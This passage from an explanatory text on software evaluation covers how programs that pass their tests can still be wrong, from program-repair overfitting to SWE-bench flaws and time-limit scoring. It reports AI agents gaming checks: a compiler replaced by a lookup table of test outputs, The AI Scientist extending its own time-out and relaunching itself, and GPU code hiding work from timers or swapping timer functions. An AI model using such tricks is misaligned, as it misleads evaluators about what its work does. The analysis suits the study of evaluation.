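People usually choose tests by hand, often to cover unusual cases, rather than drawing them at random from D, so the sample-size formula does not apply to most test suites. Hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones. The single input (9,3) always exposes "return the second number", whereas a random pair does so only about half of the time. Hand-picked tests can also be much worse. The tests (1,2), (3,9) and (0,5) all miss this error because the larger number comes second in each. A person who writes three tests in one sitting may repeat that pattern without noticing, whereas three uniformly random pairs would all have a second number at least as large as the first only about one time in eight.

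Tests that do come from real use may still depend on one another. A thousand inputs from one customer's records may contain little more information than ten, so counting them as a thousand independent tests would overstate the evidence.

True fitness weights inputs by how often they occur, regardless of how much harm an error would do. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. A suite of 300 random tests has a 0.03% chance of including such an input, and even 69,600 tests have only about a 7% chance. In a game, players might not notice the failures. In a payment system that handles a million transactions a day, the program would fail about once a day, and if the failures affected the largest payments, the losses could be serious despite a fitness of 99.9999%. An evaluator that knows where errors would do the most harm can test those inputs more heavily, but the pass rate then estimates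 fitness under D only if the evaluator corrects for the extra weight.

The inputs a program receives may also change after testing. If no input is more than 20 times as common in use as it was in testing, an error rate of at most 1% in testing guarantees an error rate of at most 20% in use. There is no such guarantee if use brings inputs that testing could never have produced. For instance, "return the second number" would pass every test if it were tested only on the meeting times from the earlier example, but it would be wrong about half of the time if it were later reused on arbitrary pairs.

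## How often are programs that pass their tests wrong?

The chance that a passing program is correct depends on how common correct programs are among the candidates and how often wrong ones pass. Evaluators rarely know either number in advance, but researchers can measure how often passing programs are correct by checking them in some other way. Automated program repair supplied the first large collections of such programs. A repair system searches for a change to a buggy program, called a *patch*, that makes every available test pass. A patch that does this is called a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct.

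In the first reports, a bug counted as fixed as long as the patched program passed its tests. GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Two later systems were tried on bugs from the same set. RSRepair, which tries random edits, reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers selected, and AE, which searches without randomness, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105.

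### Patches that delete the problem

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked these patches by first rerunning each patched program on its test suite and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. They then studied every patch that passed to see whether it removed the bug. To support each verdict that a passing patch was wrong, they produced a test that the patched program fails.

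| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Share of plausible patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

Almost three-quarters of GenProg's patches were recorded as passing tests that they actually failed, because the scripts that checked the outputs were faulty. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and didn't check the image it produced. For PHP, the evaluator used the patched interpreter to run the test script itself, so a patch that made the interpreter crash could count as a success. The test inputs were good enough to expose these patches, but the scripts didn't compare the outputs with the right answers.

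Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one command that leaves a function or the whole program early. Qi and colleagues explain that a suite often contained one test that triggered the bug and no other test of the same feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. In libtiff, for example, the bug was a badly written check for numbers too large to store. The patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do standard jobs such as decompressing files.

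*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a patch in a Java program. A method for drawing charts crashed when a chart had no data. The repair system inserted a command that makes the method return immediately, so it no longer draws anything. Both relevant tests check only that drawing does not cause a crash, so the patched program passes them.

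To test whether deletion explained the earlier successes, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3. AE matched both totals, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2. GenProg's genetic search can copy code from elsewhere in the program and combine edits over many generations, but it showed no measurable advantage over plain deletion on these bugs.

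Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg found 13 new plausible patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those errors too, it found no plausible patches. GenProg probably failed because its candidates hardly ever included a correct patch. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of these patches. If a search cannot produce a correct program, better tests can reduce the number of programs that pass, but any that still pass will be wrong.

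The error rates of 89% to 95% therefore apply to searches with few correct candidates and weak test suites, not to every program that passes its tests.

### Small programs with two test suites

Large programs are hard to judge by hand, so Smith, Barr and colleagues used tiny programs with two separate test suites each in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a study from the same year. They collected 998 buggy versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. The tasks included finding the smallest of four numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one suite from the task description. The researchers generated most of the other with a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. One suite guided the search for a repair, and the other provided *hidden tests*, which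 the researchers used only to check the result.

In the main experiment, the instructor's suite guided the search. GenProg found at least one plausible patch for 60% of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests, and RSRepair for 57%. The median patch from either system passed only 75% of the hidden tests. Many programs got worse, and when a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, both systems were more likely to worsen its behaviour on the hidden tests than to improve it.

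One of GenProg's patches shows how this happens. A student's function, meant to return the median of three numbers, works for five of the six possible orders of three different numbers. In the sixth, where the first number is the largest and the second the smallest, it ends without returning anything. GenProg, guided this time by the automatically generated suite, changed the function to return the third number in almost every case where the second is smaller than the first. This fixes the sixth order but breaks two others. Given 6, 2 and 8, for example, the student's version correctly returns 6, but the patched version returns 8.

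| Program | Generated tests, which guided the search | Possible orders of three different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Student's version | 5 of 6 correct | 5 of 6 correct |
| After GenProg's patch | 6 of 6 correct | 4 of 6 correct |

The measured score rose to 1 while the true fitness on randomly ordered numbers fell from 83% to 67%. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The instructor's suite would have caught the error because it includes all six orders. More generally, Smith and colleagues found that patches made with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches made with the generated tests did on the instructor's, although the generated tests covered every branch of a correct solution.

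The students also corrected their own programs, using an automatic grader that told them how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions also failed some of the hidden tests, and statistical tests showed no significant difference from the two repair systems. Overfitting is therefore not limited to automatic search, though these students were beginners and the result is only weak evidence about professional programmers.

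### Repairs derived from the tests

A system that works out what the code should do might make fewer errors than GenProg and RSRepair, which make blind edits. Angelix, from 2016, first finds an expression that probably causes the bug. It then calculates which values this expression must take for the tests to pass, and constructs a new expression that yields those values.

Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested Angelix, its predecessor SemFix, and two variants of Angelix that construct the new expression differently. They counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one hidden test. On a subset of the homework programs, 75% of Angelix's plausible patches overfitted, the lowest share of the four systems, and the highest share was 90%. On bugs from programming contests, Angelix again had the lowest share, at 54%, and the highest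 was 87%. These systems can calculate without error and still produce a wrong patch, because they work from the same few tests and accept the first expression that passes. That expression may give the required value on every test input and a wrong value on another input.

Xiong and colleagues describe an especially clear case from another system that derives patches from constraints. A function for replacing pieces of text crashed when one of its lists had a missing entry. The correct fix skips missing entries. Instead, the system made an entire loop depend on an unrelated option, `repeat`, which happened to be on in every test that had passed and off in every test that had failed. The patch passes the tests because it relies on a coincidence in them, just as "return the second number" does in the example of the larger of two numbers.

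Later papers often condense these findings into two ranges. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) quotes overfitting rates of 73% to 81% from Le's study and 92% to 98% from Qi's. The first pair of figures matches the four systems' averages on the contest programs and the homework programs. The second range seems to be the share of bugs without a correct patch, which was 98% for GenProg (2 of 105 bugs correctly patched), 92% for RSRepair (2 of 24) and 97% for AE (3 of 105). The share of plausible patches that were wrong was slightly lower, as the table above shows. The two shares could differ widely for a system that proposes very few patches and gets most of them right.

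### Who decides that a patch is correct?

An error rate is only as reliable as the check behind it, and in repair research the people who judge a patch are often the people who built the system that made it. Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches that 14 systems had produced for real bugs in Java programs. Earlier reviewers had judged 381 of them, or 60%, to be overfitting. The researchers then generated about 4.5 million random tests and looked for inputs on which a patched program behaved differently from the human developers' fixed version, which they treated as correct.

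These tests exposed ten incorrect patches that their developers had classified as correct. They also raised false alarms about 6 of the 257 patches that reviewers had accepted, partly because the human fixes were imperfect. Reviewers disagreed about one patch. One research team called it correct, a second team and a panel of outside programmers called it overfitting, and a third team was unsure. After an exchange of emails, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct.

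The random tests also missed 107 (28%) of the 381 patches that reviewers had judged wrong. Hidden tests are a finite suite too, so any study that relies on them alone is likely to underestimate how many passing programs are wrong.

The problem has persisted since the early systems. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) still describe overfitting as a key concern of the field. They assembled 2,274 plausible patches from more than 30 repair tools to train a model to recognise the wrong ones.

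### Tests that reject correct programs

Language models tend to make subtler mistakes than deleting a feature, so tests can easily miss them. On larger tasks, tests also reject correct programs, because a long program can meet its description in many ways and the tests may accept only one.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 with apparently sound descriptions and tests. These 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well models program.

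By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks.

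In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required code details that a correct solution does not need. One task asked for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the human developers created but the task description never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before the first test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that was not specified in the task description. One such task was based on a human fix for three separate faults in a mathematical function, but its description covers only one of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

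Both kinds of flaw are specification errors, and both make the measured score too low. They affected about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the share of flawed tasks among the rest is unknown. The audit also provides almost no evidence of how often wrong programs pass, because those programs would be found among the tasks that models solve.

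A task with such tests should be nearly impossible, so a success is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the same software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced details of some human fixes. Although the tests were hidden, these fixes had been in the models' training data.

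A fix that a model memorized from the human developers is usually a correct program, so its score is right for that program. But the score misleads people about how well the model will do on a task whose solution it has never seen. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of such leakage. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

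### Large programs built from scratch

Agents based on language models now write entire systems as well as fixing bugs in existing programs. These systems can be too long for anyone to read, so tests are often the only check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading those tests can be by giving agents 30 tasks, each with a written specification and some starter code. The researchers' own solutions range from about 1,500 lines for the smallest task, a parser for the JSON data format, to 110,000 for the largest, an operating-system kernel.

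Each task has, on average, 59 visible tests, which the agent can run as often as it likes, and 93 hidden tests. The visible tests mostly exercise one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may use a single query to join an employees table to a departments table, group the result by department and filter the groups. The researchers' own solutions pass all the tests, and the specifications require the software to handle such combinations.

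The result for each program is a gap:

$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}$$

Zhao and colleagues call it the reward hacking gap. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and several language models. Each agent worked inside an outer search that decided which version of the code to develop further. In most settings, the finished programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's programs scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search methods.

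The worst gaps grew with task size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, so the line describes the bad cases rather than the average run. It rises by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' solution, or by about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, the R² is 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some short tasks involve difficult interactions between features, and some long ones split into independent parts.

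More searching did not close the gap. In several settings the largest gaps grew as the search continued, as one would expect when a search keeps whichever version has the highest visible score.

The most extreme example came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions that a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looks up the text it receives in this table and emits code that prints the stored answer. This much larger version of the lookup table from the previous section passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

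Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search preferred the table because it scored higher:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, from earlier in the run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table that replaced it | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |

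The database in the last row shows a much more common failure. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping and filtering, and each piece worked alone. The pieces did not share column information, so the grouping code could not find a column that came from the joined table. Nothing in the program refers to the tests, and a reader of any one piece would probably find it reasonable.

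Zhao and colleagues also report an earlier experiment, in the same paper, on whether improvements found by a search carry over to new examples. It used ten optimisation tasks, such as packing and scheduling. An agent revised its program for 100 steps, guided by its score on a limited set of visible examples, and the final program was then scored on the full private set. With an ordinary search, 44% of the results were better than the starting point on the visible examples but no better on the private ones. The share ranged from 33% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 56% with GPT-5.1-Codex, though ten tasks are too few to rank the models. On a further 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a piece of code for graphics processors, and the final test was whether a whole training run became faster. The share of tasks where the visible score improved but the training run did not rose from 26% after 10 steps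 to 58% after 100. These programs were not necessarily wrong, but their better scores did not reflect the improvement the researchers wanted.

### Gaming or inability?

A "reward hacking gap" can arise because an agent has gamed its tests, as the name suggests, but also because combining features is harder than getting each one to work. Zhao and colleagues sometimes write as if any positive gap showed gaming, on the grounds that a faithful implementation would pass both sets of tests.

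Even without any gaming, ordinary mistakes could make a program pass a much smaller share of tests that combine features than of tests that use only one. Suppose each feature works in 95% of the situations in which a test uses it, and failures are independent. The program then passes 95% of single-feature tests, but only 81% of tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points, and 60% of those that combine ten, a gap of 35 points. If larger systems combine more features, the gap will also grow with the size of the task.

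Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation better than the other. Finding an exploit takes some skill, so if exploits caused most of the gap, one might expect stronger models to have larger gaps. Nearly all the programs passed almost all their visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a program fails, and weaker models fail more of them because they write worse programs. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Far more often, features did not work together or the program mishandled unusual cases.

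A worse program can have a smaller gap. Some runs on the compiler task ended with a compiler that did not work at all, so it failed both sets of tests and had a gap of zero. The real compiler in the table above had a gap of 10 points and was better than both those programs and the lookup table, but it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged, which helps show whether the agent lacked ability or feedback. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently make the features work together once the visible tests checked for it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in those cases the combinations were too difficult for the agent.

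Tests can also leave out an entire requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 had previously written a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a demanding public suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passes the entire suite. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own compiler tests, which nobody had tuned it for, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepts many invalid programs that it should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The public suite contains no tests of this kind, so the problem went unnoticed during development.

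This gap of 14.5 points cannot come from gaming the visible tests, because the compiler's developers had never used them. It also reveals a weakness in the benchmark's compiler task, where 61 of the 299 hidden tests check whether the program rejects invalid code, while the visible tests cover features of valid programs. For that fifth of the hidden tests, the agent has only the specification to go by, and it may fail them only because it read the specification less carefully than the tests.

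Models do sometimes game their tests, and training may encourage it. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, on which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. Some agents also tamper with the testing system instead of working on the program.

A test that contradicts the specification can separate gaming from inability. Suppose the specification asks for the larger of two numbers, but one visible test expects 3 for the inputs 3 and 9. A program can pass this test only by departing from the specification, so a lack of skill cannot explain a pass. An agent might still follow the test honestly, because tests sometimes express what the user wants more accurately than the specification does, as in the SWE-bench tasks that require an unmentioned function name. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by telling the agent beforehand that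 the specification takes priority and asking it to report any conflicting tests.

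## How do time limits distort the score, and how can programs profit from them?

Hidden tests can expose a program that fits only the visible ones, but programs can also gain from how an evaluator handles time limits. Every evaluator has to stop some runs and needs a rule for scoring those unfinished runs. Any such rule favours some programs that the user would not want.

### Ways to stop a run

The simplest limit is a time-out on an ordinary clock. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives each submitted program 300 seconds, to guard against crashes that hang and loops that never end. Users care about clock time, but it depends on the machine and on whatever else is running on it.

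Counting steps avoids this. *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description* (Spector, Perry and colleagues, 2003) defines a language for genetic programming whose interpreter must enforce two limits, because Push programs can call themselves and rewrite their own code. The first limit caps the number of steps, which stops endless runs, and is set to 1,000 in a sample configuration. The second stops the code from growing too large. A program that doubled a piece of its own code at every step would have more than a billion copies after 30 steps, so a step limit alone would not keep it from filling the computer's memory.

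Evaluators can also cap the number of times a loop repeats or a function calls itself. A cap on each loop only weakly limits the whole run, since three nested loops of 1,000 passes each can still run the innermost code a billion times. A cap can also change what the program does. If the evaluator ends every loop after 1,000 passes and lets the program continue, the program that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 will halt on the input 7. The evaluator has then scored a different program from the one it received, and the score is right only if users run the program with the same cap.

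A stricter approach is to allow only programs that cannot run for long. Eastwood (2013), in *Genetic Programming for the Evolution of Functions with a Discrete Unbounded Domain*, evolved programs that read a string and decide whether it belongs to a given set. Each program takes about one Turing machine step per character, so every run ends and the evaluator needs no time-out. But some sets cannot be recognised this quickly, so the search can never find a program for them.

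### Stopping after too many errors

An evaluator can save time by cutting off inaccurate programs as well as slow ones. *Tackling the Boolean Even N Parity Problem with Genetic Programming* (Gathercole and Ross, 1997) introduced *limited-error fitness*, which stops testing a candidate once its errors exceed a bound and counts the remaining tests as errors.

Under this rule, the order of the tests affects the score. With ten tests and a bound of one error, a program that is wrong only on tests 1 and 2 is stopped after test 2 and scores 0 out of 10. One that is wrong only on tests 9 and 10 scores 8 out of 10, although both would give eight right answers if allowed to finish.

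Gathercole's *An Investigation of Supervised Learning in Genetic Programming* uses this dependence on purpose. When the best program has stopped improving, the method moves the easiest tests to the end of the list, so that programs have to handle the hard ones early. It also lowers the error bound if the best program can stay within it, and raises the bound if the best program cannot. The method was tried on the task of telling whether an even number of inputs are true, which is known to be hard for genetic programming. With limited-error fitness, small populations solved versions of the task that plain genetic programming failed to solve in thousands of generations. However, there were too few runs for reliable statistics, and the changing bound often wiped out the good programs in a population.

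A search can stop testing a candidate early without changing which candidates it keeps if that candidate can no longer qualify. For example, a search that keeps only candidates that pass at least nine of the ten tests can drop any candidate at its second error.

### What is an unfinished run worth?

Suppose that program A solves six of ten tests and never halts on the other four, while program B solves eight and answers two wrongly. Which program wins depends on the scoring rule:

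| Rule | Program A | Program B | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A time-out is a failure | 60% | 80% | Guessing before the limit |
| Timed-out tests are dropped | 100% | 80% | Looping forever on hard inputs |
| Partial output counts | 60% to 100% | 80% | Writing down a guess early |
| A wrong answer costs one point and a time-out costs nothing | 6 points | 6 points | Answering only when probably right |

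The first rule, which the measured score uses, puts B ahead. That is correct if A really would run forever. But the rule penalizes a wrong guess no more than a time-out, so a program that is running out of time can't lower its score by guessing.

Dropping the timed-out tests may look fairer, since the evaluator doesn't know what the program would have answered. But it lets a program choose its own tests. This one is supposed to return the larger of two numbers:

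```
def dodge(a, b):
    while a > b:
        pass
    return b
```

If the first number is larger, `dodge` loops forever. Otherwise it correctly returns the second number. Since every run that finishes is correct, `dodge` scores 100% on any suite with at least one pair it can answer. Its true fitness on random 32-bit pairs is just over one half, the same as for a program that always returns the second number. Adding more tests would not lower its score, because the evaluator would drop every test on which `dodge` loops.

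Counting partial output makes more sense for tasks where a rough answer is useful, such as packing boxes into a small space. On a task with one right answer, a program can write a guess and never finish. Push shows how easily an evaluator can adopt this rule by accident. A Push program doesn't return an output. It leaves its results on stacks, one for each type of data, and the evaluator reads them there. A program that has been stopped also has something on its stacks, so the evaluator needs an explicit rule about whether to read it. Suppose it does, and that it puts the two input numbers on the integer stack before the run, the second on top. Then consider this Push program:

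```
( EXEC.Y ( ) )
```

The program repeats an empty instruction forever and never touches the numbers. When the time limit stops it, the second number is still on top, so it passes the three tests (1,2), (3,9) and (0,5) from the earlier example without computing anything.

The last rule in the table penalizes wrong answers but not missing ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses w points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With w = 1 the threshold is one half, and A and B tie. With w = 2 it is two thirds, and A wins by six points to four. The software-verification contest described earlier uses this idea with a much larger penalty. The rule suits tasks where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but the user has to choose w to reflect how much more.

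### Subtracting the running time

The obvious way to reward programs for speed as well as correctness is to subtract a penalty for running time from the score. Suppose the penalty is the fraction of the time limit that the program uses. A program that guesses instantly and is right half the time scores 0.50. A program that is right 95% of the time but uses 60% of the limit scores 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the search keeps the guessing program.

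A smaller penalty would reverse the result. If the evaluator multiplies the penalty by one half, the careful method scores 0.65 and wins. The two methods tie at a multiplier of 0.75. The same programs can also rank differently on different hardware. On a computer twice as fast, the careful method uses only 0.3 of the limit and wins even with the full penalty.

Using time only to choose between equally accurate programs is safer, because speed then cannot make up for a wrong answer. Benchmarks for fast code often apply a version of this rule. For example, Lin and colleagues give a program credit for speed only if its outputs pass a check.

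### Correct programs that are too slow

Even the sensible rule, which counts a time-out as a failure, penalizes programs that are correct but slow. Suppose program C gives the right answer on all ten tests but needs 12 seconds on seven of them. It would score 100% with a 13-second limit but only 30% with a 10-second limit, which is lower than the score of a program that guesses and is right half the time.

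The time limit also affects what the search finds later. People often write a slow program that works and then speed it up, and a search could do the same if the slow version survived long enough to have descendants. A tight limit removes the slow version immediately, so the next generation consists of variations on programs that are fast but only partly right.

An evaluator can avoid time-outs by testing only small inputs, but this exchanges truncation error for sampling error. For example, a program that sorts a list by trying every possible order, with a limit of one million orders, can always sort nine items (362,880 orders) but not ten (3,628,800). If the evaluator cuts its test lists to four items so that such programs can finish, a program that goes through the list three times, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, also passes every test. Three passes always sort four items,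 but they fail on most long lists.

### When a preference for speed helps

There is some evidence to the contrary. In genetic programming, slow programs are often needlessly complicated, and complicated programs may fit chance patterns in the data. *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* (Sambo, Azad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether favouring quick programs would make the results more accurate on new data.

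The task was to find a formula that predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Most attempts to keep formulas simple limit their length, but a longer formula can describe a simpler curve. For example, 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x describes a straight line, though it is longer than sin(x), which describes a wave. The time a formula takes to compute depends on both its length and the difficulty of its operations.

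Sambo and colleagues let up to 50 new formulas run side by side, without subtracting time from their scores. Each formula could enter the population as soon as it finished, if it was more accurate than the worst of five existing members. A quick formula could therefore start breeding while slower ones were still running, but a slow formula could still enter if it was accurate enough.

On all six problems, the race produced significantly more accurate formulas on unseen data than standard genetic programming did. For the best formula on each problem, the gain in the accuracy score ranged from 0.1% to 25%. The race also beat standard genetic programming with a length control. It needed 11% to 40% fewer evaluations than the standard method to reach the same accuracy on the training data.

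The researchers then tried four methods that put direct pressure on running time. In most comparisons, all four gave simpler formulas than the race did, but they were less accurate on every problem. An earlier study by the same group found that direct control of running time outperformed standard genetic programming, so some pressure seems useful, but a stronger preference for speed reduced accuracy.

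It is less clear that the race works by preventing overfitting. On five of the six problems it also improved accuracy on the training data, so part of the benefit may come from a better search. On one problem it produced more complicated formulas than the standard method, and they were still more accurate. The experiments also provide little evidence about time-outs, because the formulas contain no loops and so always finish, and the race delays slow candidates without cutting them off.

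### Getting more time

A program that can change its own time limit can finish its work without running faster. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to think up experiments, run them and write papers about the results. In the first release, the company gave the system a template of working code to modify. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time-out instead of making it faster, according to the company's account quoted in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*.

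In another run, the system added a command that started its own script again. According to the company's paper, quoted in *Danger AI Scientist Danger*, the number of running processes grew until someone had to intervene. A time limit on a single process might not have helped, since the copies it started might have kept running after it ended.

There is little evidence that the AI was trying to escape its restrictions in these incidents, although they were widely reported that way. The time-out seems to have been written into the experiment script, which the system had been asked to edit. The prompts in the released code don't mention the time-out or forbid changing it. In its notes, the system recorded that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and suggested raising the limit or adding some way to handle time-outs. It needed a finished experiment to continue, and raising the limit was the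 most direct way to get one. In the released version, a separate program enforces the limit.

### Getting a low reading on the clock

The largest body of evidence comes from programs for graphics processors, or GPUs, which do most of the computing in AI. Faster GPU code saves a lot of money, so several groups have trained or prompted language models to write it. A typical evaluator checks a program's output against a reference, then times the program over many runs. A program can raise its score by doing the work during the check and skipping or hiding it during the timed runs.

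GPUs make it fairly easy to hide work from a timer. The main processor puts jobs into queues called streams, and the GPU works through them while the main processor does something else. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster GPU code, timed its programs with markers on the main stream. Some programs created extra streams and put their work there, so the GPU reached the second marker before it finished the work. In the initial version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) did this, and the programs as a whole appeared to run 18 times as fast as the reference.

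Lin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA saw more varied tricks when they ran agents on 235 GPU tasks. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some programs computed the answer once, during the check, and copied the stored result whenever they were timed. Others returned an object that looked like an answer but did the calculation only when it was compared with the reference, after the timer had stopped. A few replaced the function that reads the timer.

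One case may have started as a bug. NVIDIA's software can save time by recording a series of GPU operations and replaying them later. A program used this feature with a library that did not use the stream being recorded. The first pass did the calculation and left the right answer in memory, so the program passed the check. But the recording was empty, so each timed replay did no work and finished almost instantly. A search can exploit an accident like this just by keeping the program with the best time.

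The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first covers a single trick in training runs with an unprotected timer, while the second covers everything NVIDIA's checks caught, and those checks may have missed some cases.

### Getting a slow opponent

A speed score is usually the reference program's time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate can also look fast because the reference is slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found this in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 GPU tasks. Its reference programs use PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with default settings. These leave off an option, enabled by one line of code, that lets PyTorch use special circuits for multiplying matrices on modern NVIDIA chips, with little loss of accuracy.

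Zhang and colleagues switched it on, added hidden tests, and measured seven language models again in May 2026. GPT-5.5, the best of them, had appeared to write code that ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. That figure fell to 0.88, so its programs were slower than the library they were meant to beat. No model's code matched PyTorch's speed on average.

Most of the drop came from the new, faster reference, which alone affected 21.2% of the 250 tasks. The hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and 2.4% were affected by both. The hidden tests caught programs that relied on the visible inputs, including one that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. All the visible inputs were positive or zero, so the program returned them unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

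The programs that merely beat a slow reference solved the task as the benchmark set it. The mistake was in the benchmark, so this is a specification error. The results also don't rule out that the models can write fast code. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, GPT-5.5's programs were 1.63 times as fast as the reference on tasks that combine several operations.

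### Noisy timings

Even with no tricks and a fair reference, the same program's running time varies from run to run. Other jobs compete for the processor, the operating system changes the processor's speed to save power, and data from the previous run may or may not still be in fast memory.

This noise matters most for programs that finish close to the limit. Suppose a correct program takes 9.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, and the limit is 10 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about 16% of its runs will time out, and the chance of passing all ten tests is about 18%. If a busy machine slows all ten runs together, the program may pass every test one day and almost none the next.

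Selection also makes programs look faster than they are, just as it inflates test scores. If 1,000 equally fast candidates are each timed once with a random error of about 2%, the one with the best time will look about 6.5% faster than average. Timing the winner again removes most of this error.

Sambo and colleagues steadied their timings by stopping background services, fixing the processor's speed and reserving processors for the experiment. They also measured the time the processor spent on the program, excluding time spent waiting. After that, a single measurement per formula was enough. Lin and colleagues likewise fixed the GPU's clock speed, ran one program at a time on each GPU, and cleared its fast memory before every timed run. They discarded ten warm-up runs, timed 50 more, repeated this three times and reported the average.

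### Keeping the clock out of reach

Counting steps removes the noise, because a program that stops after 1,000 steps on one machine stops at the same point on every other. It works well when the evaluator controls the interpreter, as with Push. But steps are only a rough guide to real time. Adding two numbers and copying a long list may each count as one step, so a search with a step limit will tend to prefer instructions that do a lot of work at once. Step counts would be unsuitable for GPU code, where the aim is speed on real hardware.

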